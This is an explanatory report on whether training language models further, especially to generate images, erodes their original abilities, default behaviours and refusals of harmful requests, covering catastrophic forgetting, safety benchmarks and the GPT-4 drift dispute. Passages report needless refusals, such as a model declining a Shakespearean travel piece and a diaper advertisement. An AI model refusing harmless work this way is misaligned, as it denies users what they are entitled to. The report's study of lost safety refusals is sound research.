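# Whether Adding Modalities to a Foundation Model Costs the Behaviour It Started With

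## Foundation models, further training and unified modalities

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The best-known kind is the language model, which produces text. Developers usually continue training such a model from its existing weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it follows instructions, writes code, takes in pictures or speech, or produces pictures. "Further training" here covers all such training, including fine-tuning and continued pretraining. The question is whether a model that gains an ability this way keeps what the initial model could do and tended to do, including its command of language, its knowledge and its refusals of harmful requests. The main case is the unification of modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, images and sound), in which a single model learns both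 to interpret and to produce images.

### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Almost all current models do this with a transformer, a stack of layers that each have two main parts. Attention combines information from different positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network transforms each position separately.

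During pretraining, developers run the network over trillions of tokens and adjust the weights so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. The quantity they minimise is the negative log-likelihood, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, write as a sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the text. Perplexity turns that sum into a per-token average and undoes the logarithm:

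$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models split the text into tokens in the same way.

Pretraining takes up most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole pipeline for the Allen Institute for AI's open model of the same name, and gives training times for the version with 32 billion weights. On a cluster of 1,024 processors, the base model took about 47 days. Most of that was spent on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, and about two and a half days on a smaller, more selective mix and on long documents. Turning the base model into one that reasons step by step before answering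 took about nine more days.

That second phase, post-training, exists because a base model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or produce five more questions of the same kind, since web pages contain both patterns. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their method, which turned the base model GPT-3 into OpenAI's InstructGPT, became the template for later assistants. The researchers first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the assistant on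 31,000 further prompts to score well with that reward model.

The first of these steps, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but uses requests followed by good answers as the training text. Training adjusts the weights to make those exact answers more probable. The model didn't write these answers, so their wording may be quite unlike anything it would have produced. The last step, reinforcement learning (RL), has no target text. The model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

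Recent pipelines vary the training method. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it needs no reward model, while RL with verifiable rewards replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct.

Each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, so "the model before training" can refer to any of several checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists four public checkpoints: the base model, then one each after SFT, DPO and RL. Olmo 3 has three lines of post-training that start from the same base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies RL with no SFT. Anyone who claims that a model lost something through further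 training therefore has to name the checkpoint they are comparing it with.

### How far the weights and the outputs move

SFT and RL differ in the signal they train on. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, concerns which numbers training may change, and developers can combine it with either. In ordinary full fine-tuning every weight can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead freeze each original weight matrix *W*₀ and learn a small correction beside it. For an input *x* the layer computes

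$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank *r*, is far smaller than the dimensions of *W*₀. In GPT-3 an attention matrix has 12,288 rows and as many columns, which makes about 151 million numbers. With *r* = 4, *B* and *A* together have fewer than 100,000. Hu and colleagues start *B* at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the initial one, and anyone who later subtracts *BA* gets the original matrix back.

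The frozen weights do not guarantee frozen behaviour, however. The layer's output is the sum of both terms, and a small correction to many layers can change what the model writes. It is therefore useful to measure the change in outputs as well as the change in weights, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the next token *t*:

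$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Its value also depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the initial model begins its reply to a request with a refusal 90% of the time, and the further-trained model does so only 50% of the time. If we count each reply as either a refusal or compliance, the divergence (using natural logarithms) is 0.37 with the initial model as *P* and 0.51 with the roles reversed. The average is weighted by *P*, so cases that are rare under *P* count for little, even if they have become common under *Q*.

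### How images and sound enter a language model

A transformer operates on vectors, so it converts each text token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer. Other kinds of input can join the sequence if they are converted into vectors of the same length. In the most common design, a separate network called an encoder turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and a projector maps those vectors into the language model's embedding space.

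LLaVA, an early and influential example, needed few new parts. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used a single matrix to connect the image encoder of an existing model, CLIP, to the language model Vicuna. They first trained only that matrix, on 595,000 images with captions. As long as the language weights stay frozen, the model's responses to prompts without images cannot change. In the second stage they also updated the language model, on 158,000 examples of instructions about images, so those responses could change. Later models often unfreeze more. Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, starts from the Qwen2.5 language model, and *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a second training stage that updates the encoder, projector and language model together.

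Sound can be handled the same way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an Alibaba model in which separate encoders feed audio and images into a component that writes text, the "Thinker". A second component, the "Talker", produces speech from the Thinker's internal representations and text.

The alternative is to convert images and sound into discrete tokens like those used for text. An image tokenizer compresses a picture into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the number of its nearest match in a fixed list, the codebook. The result is a string of integers that a matching decoder can turn back into a picture. Developers add the codebook entries to the language model's vocabulary, and the model then processes image tokens the same way it processes words. Some systems use both methods at once. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for example, feeds audio to one transformer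 in two parallel streams, one of continuous vectors and one of discrete tokens.

### How a model comes to produce images

With discrete tokens, a model can generate images the same way it generates text. It predicts image tokens one after another, and the decoder turns them into an image. Most of the leading image generators use diffusion instead. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, training adds random noise to an image in many small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

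Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, distinguish two ways to combine diffusion with a language model. The first attaches a separate diffusion model. The language model produces a small number of vectors that summarise what to draw, and an adapter passes them on. Some systems of this kind freeze the language model, so its text behaviour cannot change, as in LLaVA's first stage. Deng and colleagues argue that using a separate diffusion model creates a bottleneck, because a long conversation has to fit into those few vectors. The second way puts both jobs inside one transformer, which takes far more computation to train but keeps the full context available in every layer. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling the two approaches "shallow" and "deep" fusion.

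Designs that put both jobs in one transformer differ in how many weights the jobs share. Sharing matters because training for one job can change weights the other depends on. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks four models from most to least sharing.

Meta's **Chameleon** uses a single transformer and a single next-token objective for any mixture of text and images. As *MoMa* (2024) describes, its tokenizer turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, and these codes share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries with the text tokens.

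**Omni-Diffusion** shares its backbone almost as fully but doesn't generate tokens from left to right. Its developers started from Dream-7B, a masked-diffusion text model, and added 8,192 image tokens and 16,384 speech tokens to the vocabulary. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in a sequence with a mask symbol, and the model learns to restore them (*Omni-Diffusion*, 2026). Only masked positions count towards the loss. To generate, the model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several rounds, beginning where its predictions are most confident. Text, images and speech all use the same training objective. Spoken input is the exception to the shared scheme, because it enters through an encoder and an adapter.

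Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reason that interpreting an image and generating one call for different representations, so **Janus-Pro**, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, handles the two tasks separately. An encoder extracts meaning from images for interpretation, while a tokenizer converts images for generation into discrete codes. Each path has its own adapter, and a separate prediction layer outputs image tokens. Both paths share one transformer, which starts as DeepSeek's own language model. Training initially keeps the transformer's weights fixed while updating the adapters and the image prediction layer, then updates the transformer in later stages.

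**BAGEL**, from ByteDance, separates the transformer itself into two "experts". Deng and colleagues made the second by copying all the trainable weights of a Qwen2.5 language model. The original weights process text and the images the model interprets. The copy processes only the image representations used for generation, which it learns to turn from noise into pictures by a method closely related to diffusion. The full model has 14 billion weights, of which 7 billion are active for any one token. The split includes the attention weights as well as the feed-forward networks. Wang and colleagues describe it as a split between feed-forward networks alone, but Deng and colleagues tested that variant and did not adopt it, and Wang and colleagues' own experiments train attention weights that belong only to BAGEL's generation side. The two experts share the attention operation, so all tokens stand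 in one sequence and those in one expert can draw on those in the other. The separation is therefore incomplete during training, because an error in a generated image can still, through attention, alter the weights that processed the prompt, unless the developers freeze them.

### Unification as a process

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a safety benchmark, defines a unified model by what it can do, however it was trained. The model must support at least one understanding task, such as answering a question about a photograph, and at least one generation task, such as drawing a picture from a description. The paper defines unification as the learning process that turns an initial model, usually one built from a language model, into a unified model. By this definition, LLaVA underwent further training but not unification, because it never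 learned to produce images.

Peng and colleagues deliberately define the process broadly, to include changes to architecture, training objective and data. In practice all of these tend to change together, so any difference between the model before and after is the effect of the whole recipe. Attributing it to image generation itself requires a more controlled experiment. The starting point can also be ambiguous. Deng and colleagues name Qwen2.5 as the source of BAGEL's weights, while Peng and colleagues list the instruction-tuned version, which has already learned to behave as an assistant. Janus-Pro, in the same list, comes from a base model without that training, so it had no learned assistant behaviour to lose.

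Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch on mixed text and images, around 10 trillion tokens according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024), so there was never a text-only Chameleon whose behaviour the images could have altered. Researchers can compare it with a separate language model of similar size, but the two will differ in many ways besides the images. A before-and-after comparison becomes possible only when someone trains the finished Chameleon further.

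## What counts as the base model's behaviour, and as a cost to it

Even when the starting checkpoint is available, comparing the later model with it requires deciding what "behaviour" means. The word covers at least three things, and further training can change one without changing another.

A capability is what a model can do when suitably prompted. A single prompt can't settle whether the model has one, because a failed prompt might succeed with different wording and a correct answer may be a guess. A disposition is what the model tends to do by default, such as refusing, hedging or wrapping its code in a formatted block. The distribution of outputs is the probability the model gives to every possible reply to every prompt. This is the strictest of the three senses of behaviour. If the distribution hasn't changed, capabilities and dispositions can't have changed either, but it can change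 a lot without affecting test scores.

In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro on medical abstracts with LoRA and found that it wrote very differently afterwards, although its scores on four standard benchmarks did not get worse. They used MAUVE, a measure of how alike two collections of text are, with 1 as the top score, to compare the English each fine-tuned version wrote freely with the initial model's. Versions fine-tuned on images scored 0.95 and 0.92, but the medical version scored only 0.21. Colasurdo and colleagues call a capability retained only if its score stays within measurement noise, and they count any large movement as a change in behaviour "whatever its sign".

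### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift

The best-known argument about this distinction concerns the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. Both are long obsolete, and the case is now useful only as a lesson in measurement. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions the same questions. For one test in the first edition of the study, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version got 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

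But all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out and tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of those prime as well, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that none of the four models could test whether a number was prime, and that the change was in each model's default answer.

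The October 2023 edition of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites. Its counts of right and wrong answers yield a separate score for each kind of number:

| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it did about as well as chance. The March version's 84% isn't strong evidence of skill, because the composites were easy to identify. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but it fits the result Narayanan and Kapoor got after excluding every composite with a factor below 30.

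Along with the change in the default answer, the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June, even though the prompt asked the model to think step by step. The effect is clearer on a task that the October edition added, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) With the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out the working that made the March version accurate.

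That is a real fall in performance, and a balanced set of questions doesn't explain it away. But the model lost a capability only if no other prompt would have brought the working back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to stay largely the same between such versions, because a model acquires them in pretraining, which developers don't repeat, while fine-tuning mostly elicits or suppresses them. Their reply shows that the first edition contained no evidence of lost capability, though fine-tuning might still be able to destroy one.

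GPT-4 became more capable at coding but less disposed to return only code when asked. Chen and colleagues gave two versions of the model 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of replies that ran unedited and passed the tests fell from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70% between versions.

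A model's output distribution can shift while a summary figure hardly changes, as GPT-3.5's answers to 1,506 opinion-poll questions show. It gave an opinion on 94.3% of the questions in March and 96.7% in June, but 27% of its answers were different. Some of that difference is chance, since these models pick their words partly at random. But running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real shift.

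### Four possible baselines

People use "base model" both for a model that has only been pretrained and for whatever model a project started from. The ambiguity matters because the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. For example, Peng and colleagues sent Janus-Pro 630 harmful text requests and judged 63.5% of its responses safe, meaning the model either refused or wrote something harmless. The table compares that figure with the possible baselines.

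| Baseline | Question it answers | Candidate for Janus-Pro | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint from which training started | What did this training change? | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | Not tested |
| An assistant version of that checkpoint | What does a user give up by choosing the new model over the ordinary assistant? | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 91.7% |
| A specialised sibling | How does a model for both jobs compare with one built for a single job? | DeepSeek-VL-7B-Base | 64.8% |
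| | | DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat | 97.8% |
| A text-only twin trained on the same text | Did the added modality make the difference? | None tested | – |

The two DeepSeek-VL models interpret images but don't produce them. The gap of 34 points between Janus-Pro and the Chat version probably reflects mostly the Chat version's safety training, which Janus-Pro never had, so it doesn't measure the effect of unification. Peng and colleagues take the gap as a sign that unification can make a model less safe, but Janus-Pro started from a pretrained-only model. The other DeepSeek-VL model, which has had no safety training either, scores within 1.3 points of Janus-Pro, a difference of about eight requests out of 630. The two also refuse outright about equally often (39.8% of the time for Janus-Pro and 40.3% for the DeepSeek-VL model). The 34-point gap still matters to a user choosing between Janus-Pro and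 the Chat version.

BAGEL is different. Peng and colleagues list its starting point as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which responded safely to 98.1% of the same requests, compared with 51.4% for BAGEL. If the listing is right, the initial model already refused unsafe requests, and further training could have weakened that behaviour.

Most pretrained-only models refuse some harmful requests, so they have refusals to lose. In the research post *Base LLMs refuse too*, three such models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates of 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. One likely source is the training data, which may contain transcripts of ChatGPT refusing requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 refused about half the requests in *Base LLMs refuse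 too*, and its training data predate ChatGPT. Developers also filter pretraining data for harmful material, and some add instructions and text written by earlier models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds safety training into pretraining. Its best variant cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 9.9% to 1.0% before any fine-tuning.

"Unaligned" is therefore a matter of degree, and a model that starts out refusing 35% of harmful requests can lose at most 35 percentage points. The starting rate also depends heavily on the prompt. In the discussion below *Base LLMs refuse too*, one contributor reports that Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of the time under a bare prompt. It refused 100% of the time when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of those refusals were claims not to understand. A fair comparison has to use the same prompt format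 before and after the modality is added, or show that the format makes no difference.

The text-only twin is the most expensive of the four baselines, because someone has to train a second model, but it is the only one designed to isolate the effect of the added modality. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes one such pair, matched in size, text and computation, and reports no loss of language ability in the multimodal model. Researchers have to choose what to hold equal, though. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) keeps the text at 250 billion tokens and adds up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, so the multimodal model can get up to 30% more training. That design shows whether the extra data harm what the model learns from the text, but not what happens when a developer with a fixed budget must give up some text to make room for images. Results from models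 that learned from both kinds of data early on also don't show what happens to a finished language model that is later trained to generate images.

### Why further training can change old behaviour

The general case for expecting a change doesn't depend on any particular architecture. It has three premises:

1. The initial model has behaviour worth keeping on inputs that the new training data do not cover.
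2. The new training changes weights on which that behaviour depends.
3. The new training objective does not penalise such a change.

Therefore the behaviour can change.

Training calculates its loss from the model's outputs on the new examples. Many settings of the weights may fit those examples equally well but produce different replies to an old question about, say, tax law. If the loss doesn't measure that difference, the objective doesn't steer training towards the setting that preserves the old reply.

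The first premise has to be checked separately for each behaviour. If the starting model was only pretrained, the premise largely fails for refusals but not for grammar or factual knowledge, which pretraining supplies in full. The premise does not apply to Chameleon, which had no initial model.

The second premise doesn't hold when the weights are frozen, as in LLaVA's first stage. It also doesn't hold when developers use a separate copy of the weights for the new job and freeze the originals. With LoRA, it fails only while the adapter is switched off. With the adapter on, even a small correction can matter. Colasurdo and colleagues trained one that changed the weights by only 1.9%, measured by overall magnitude, yet cut the model's perplexity on Welsh text by 76%.

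Developers can also confine safety training to weights that matter little for anything else. In a text-only experiment, Yu and colleagues searched for a small set of components that could produce refusals by themselves and trained only those, which made up less than 1% of the model's parameters. On average, the model kept 99.58% of its original capabilities.

Rehearsal, which mixes old kinds of data into the new training, targets the third premise by making the objective penalise mistakes on the old material. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that adding text-only instructions to image training reduced the loss of Basque text ability relative to the original language model. Some loss remained, possibly because there were too few text examples.

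The other way to defeat the premise is to anchor the model to its old outputs. The training loss gains a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{new}}\,\|\,P_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here *P*<sub>old</sub> is the initial model's distribution over the next token, *P*<sub>new</sub> is that of the model in training, and λ is the weight on departures from *P*<sub>old</sub>. Colasurdo and colleagues tested this on Janus-Pro by taking an adapter they had trained on Welsh and continuing to train it on anime images. With no term in the loss for text, the model's perplexity on ordinary English rose to 229.8, from 13.7 for the initial model. With an anchor on the text outputs, it ended at 13.5, and the model learned the image style just as well.

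An anchor protects only what its reference model could do. The reference here was the original Janus-Pro, which was poor at Welsh. The first round of training lowered perplexity on Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6. It then rose to 4,634 without the anchor and to 169 with it. The anchored model was far better at Welsh than the unanchored one, but still worse than the original Janus-Pro.

The argument shows that the base model's behaviour can change, not that it must. When Colasurdo and colleagues applied the same image training directly to the original Janus-Pro, again with no term for text, English perplexity went from 13.71 to 13.78. All three premises held, yet the text ability they measured barely changed. A change can also be an improvement. After the Welsh training alone, English perplexity had fallen slightly, to 12.2. We need experiments to find out how much the behaviour changes and whether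 it gets better or worse.

The premises apply equally to a language model fine-tuned on more text, since none of them involves images or sound. Behaviour can change without a new modality, as GPT-4's answers to text prompts did between March and June 2023. To attribute a loss to the new modality, a researcher has to show that adding it does more damage than a comparable amount of further training on text.

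### When a change is a cost

A lost capability is the simplest case. More ability never makes a model worse at a task, so less of it is a cost, though perhaps one worth paying. Dispositions are harder to judge, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this difference into mathematical form. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success on a task is

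$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The chance of success goes up with θ and never comes down. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

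Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper limit *b*<sub>u</sub>, and becomes less likely as θ moves outside that range in either direction.

How large a shift can be before it does harm depends on the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a model that prefers red things to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

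Refusal fits this pattern because a model can fail either by helping with harmful requests or by refusing too many ordinary ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces needless refusals to the training examples, from which the model learns to treat some of the harmless wording in harmful requests as a reason to refuse. *Beyond Safe Data* gives two examples from a model called SafeLM, which declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate", and to design an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children.

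If further training removes refusals like these, the overall refusal rate falls but the model improves. A test of only harmful requests can't detect that improvement, and a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover needless refusals, and they measure usefulness separately for this reason. Showing that a model has lost its refusals requires testing it on both harmful and harmless requests.

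Researchers sometimes remove a model's refusals on purpose. They train "helpful-only" models to comply with every request so that they can measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines unwanted side effects of this training and finds that they are not inevitable, since changes to the training data can mitigate them. Only these side effects count as a cost, because the loss of refusals is intended.

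Many changes of style do no harm unless someone depends on the old style. The formatting marks that GPT-4 began to put around its code are convenient for a person reading a chat window, but they break a program that runs the reply directly. GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March 2023 but only about 22% in June, when it often declined by explaining that an AI has no personal opinions. People could disagree about whether that change is a loss of helpfulness or a sensible default.

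Users can lose something whether or not the developer intended the change. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability, because they have built prompts and software around how the model used to respond. OpenAI kept old versions available at the time, but only for a few months, after which developers had to move to the new one and find out what no longer worked.

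## Catastrophic forgetting, and whether a lost ability is erased or only harder to reach

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is a large loss of earlier abilities that follows later training on something else. In 1989 two researchers described a small neural network that lost everything it knew after a few rounds of training on new material, though Narayanan and Kapoor later expected fine-tuning to leave most of a model's capabilities in place. A low test score can't show whether an ability is gone or the model has only stopped using it. The difference matters in practice because a better prompt or a small repair may bring back an unused ability, but the model has to learn an erased one again.

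### The first experiments

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen taught the 1989 network addition. They first trained it on 17 "ones" sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. They then stopped training it on those and trained it on 17 "twos" sums, from 2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and from 1 + 2 to 9 + 2. Within one to five rounds, its score on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. The first rounds of new training disrupted even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

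In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually as they learned the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its memory of the first list collapsed, although it easily learned both lists when they trained it on them together. They also tried larger networks, different learning rates and freezing some connections, but none of these helped enough to solve the problem.

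Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. The networks' ability to tell those items from new ones also did not improve steadily as they learned more, and sometimes it got worse.

French attributes the problem to storing all of a network's knowledge in one shared set of weights. A lookup table stores each answer separately, so adding an entry doesn't change the others, but the table can't answer a question that isn't in it. A network can answer unfamiliar questions because every weight contributes to many answers. For the same reason, a change that corrects one answer also affects others. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity problem, because a system has to be plastic enough to learn and stable enough to keep what it has learned. Many early remedies made the network use different units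 for different items, which reduced forgetting but made the network generalise less well.

### A worked example

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let it multiply each input by its weight and add the results:

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

With weights (1, 1), the model outputs 2 for the input (1, 1), which we take to be correct. Now suppose the new training data contain only the input (1, 0), with a target of 3. The model's current output, 1, is too low. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so *w*₁ rises while *w*₂, whose input is zero, stays the same. Training ends with weights (3, 1). The model now correctly outputs 3 for the new input, but its output for the old one has changed from 2 to 4.

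The weights (3, −1) would have fit both examples, since they give 3 for the new input and 3 − 1 = 2 for the old one, so the model had enough capacity for both answers. Training stopped at (3, 1) because the error on the new example was already zero there and the loss didn't include the old example. If training had alternated between the two examples, it would have ended at (3, −1), the only pair of weights that fits both. The forgetting came from the order of training, as it did for the network that could learn two lists together but not one after the other.

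Foundation models have an advantage over these networks because they have already learned from a great deal of data. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a summary of an early workshop on the problem, describes Hetherington's proposal to train a network on many similar items before the sequence of new tasks begins. French reports that catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning after such pretraining in a highly structured domain. This happens because a network that has learned a domain's regularities needs to change little to fit another example of them. The protection should be weaker when the new material follows regularities the model has not learned, such as those in strings of image codes for a model trained only on text.

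### Protecting the weights or the outputs

Two classic remedies for forgetting add a penalty to the new task's loss, one for changes to weights important to the old task and the other for changes to the model's old outputs.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the first, elastic weight consolidation. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes its loss as

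$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task B, θ\*<sub>A,i</sub> is the value of weight *i* after training on the old task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *F*<sub>i</sub> is the importance of weight *i*, for which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the definition

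$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log p(y \mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The average is over examples from the old task. If a small change in a weight would greatly change the probability of the old answers, *F*<sub>i</sub> is large and the penalty keeps that weight close to its old value. Weights that hardly matter to the old task can change freely.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from probability theory. The old data make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and the resulting probability distribution contains all the information about the old task. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with a bell curve centred on the old weights, narrow for important weights and wide for unimportant ones. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that curve, multiplied by an adjustable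 strength λ.

The approximation treats each weight separately, which causes errors even in the two-weight example. If we assume the answers contain random noise with a variance of 1, both weights have an importance of 1 on the old input. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the new loss, training ends at (2, 1), where the model outputs 2 instead of 3 for the new question and 3 instead of 2 for the old one. Weights of (3, −1) would give both correct answers, because the changes to the two weights cancel out on the old input. Training doesn't reach them because the method penalizes each change separately. A full table of importances for pairs of weights would capture the cancellation, but for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 49 quintillion entries.

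The second remedy comes from *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016), which adds abilities to an image-recognition network when the original training data is no longer available. The method feeds the new task's inputs to the old network, records its outputs and penalises the new network for departing from them. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, adapt it to models that answer in text. Their penalty is a KL divergence, like the anchor that Colasurdo and colleagues used on Janus-Pro, but the old distribution comes first, so the penalty is largest where the new model gives a low probability to tokens the old one rated likely. They also flatten both distributions before comparing them, so that less likely tokens count for more.

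Learning without forgetting needs no old data, but it penalises changes to the old behaviour only on new inputs. In the two-weight example, the old model's answer to (1, 0) was 1, which contradicts the new target, and training never uses the old input. With λ = 1 and squared differences as the penalty, training again ends at (2, 1). If the penalty used the old input instead, training would reach (3, −1). Real tasks usually conflict less sharply, and Li and Hoiem report results similar to those from also training on the original data.

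Elastic weight consolidation needs examples of the old task, though perhaps only a few. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that 200 were enough for a stable estimate of each weight's importance on a standard dataset of small images. For a foundation model, the old task is everything it learned in pretraining, so choosing representative examples is much harder.

### Forgetting as a wrong guess about the task

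These remedies are based on the assumption that a worse score means lost knowledge, which researchers questioned early on. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff judged a network by whether its output still matched the original answer. French describes another measure, "savings", which Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. It is the time saved when a network relearns old material compared with learning it the first time. Networks that appeared to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, so something must have remained. Later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

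French also reports an experiment in which rats failed this test. They learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. Switching back to 40 seconds took them as long as the first switch, which suggests that none of the original learning remained. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them.

With a language model there is another possibility, because the same model handles many tasks and has to work out from the prompt which one the user wants. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding catastrophic forgetting in language models via implicit inference*, propose that fine-tuning skews this guess towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. One way to express the idea is

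$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})\;P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt},\text{task})$$

This sum separates two ways a model can fail after fine-tuning, though a model doesn't literally compute it. Fine-tuning may damage the second factor, the ability to do a task once the model has identified it. Or it may change only the first factor, how the model identifies the task, so that the model does a different task competently. In that case, a prompt that makes the task clearer should restore the old performance.

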